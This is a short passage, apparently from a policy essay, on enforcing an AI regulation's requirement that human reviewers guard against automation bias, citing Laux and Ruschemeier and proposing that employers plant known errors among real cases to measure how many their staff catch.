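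The requirement to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is difficult to prove in a particular case, partly because nobody may know what the right decision would have been. They recommend that the technical standards being developed for the Act refer to current research on how people use AI. Planted errors could help prove automation bias, at least where a right answer exists. An employer who put some among real cases would know the right answers to the planted ones, and could show a regulator how many its staff had caught and how many good recommendations they had rejected.
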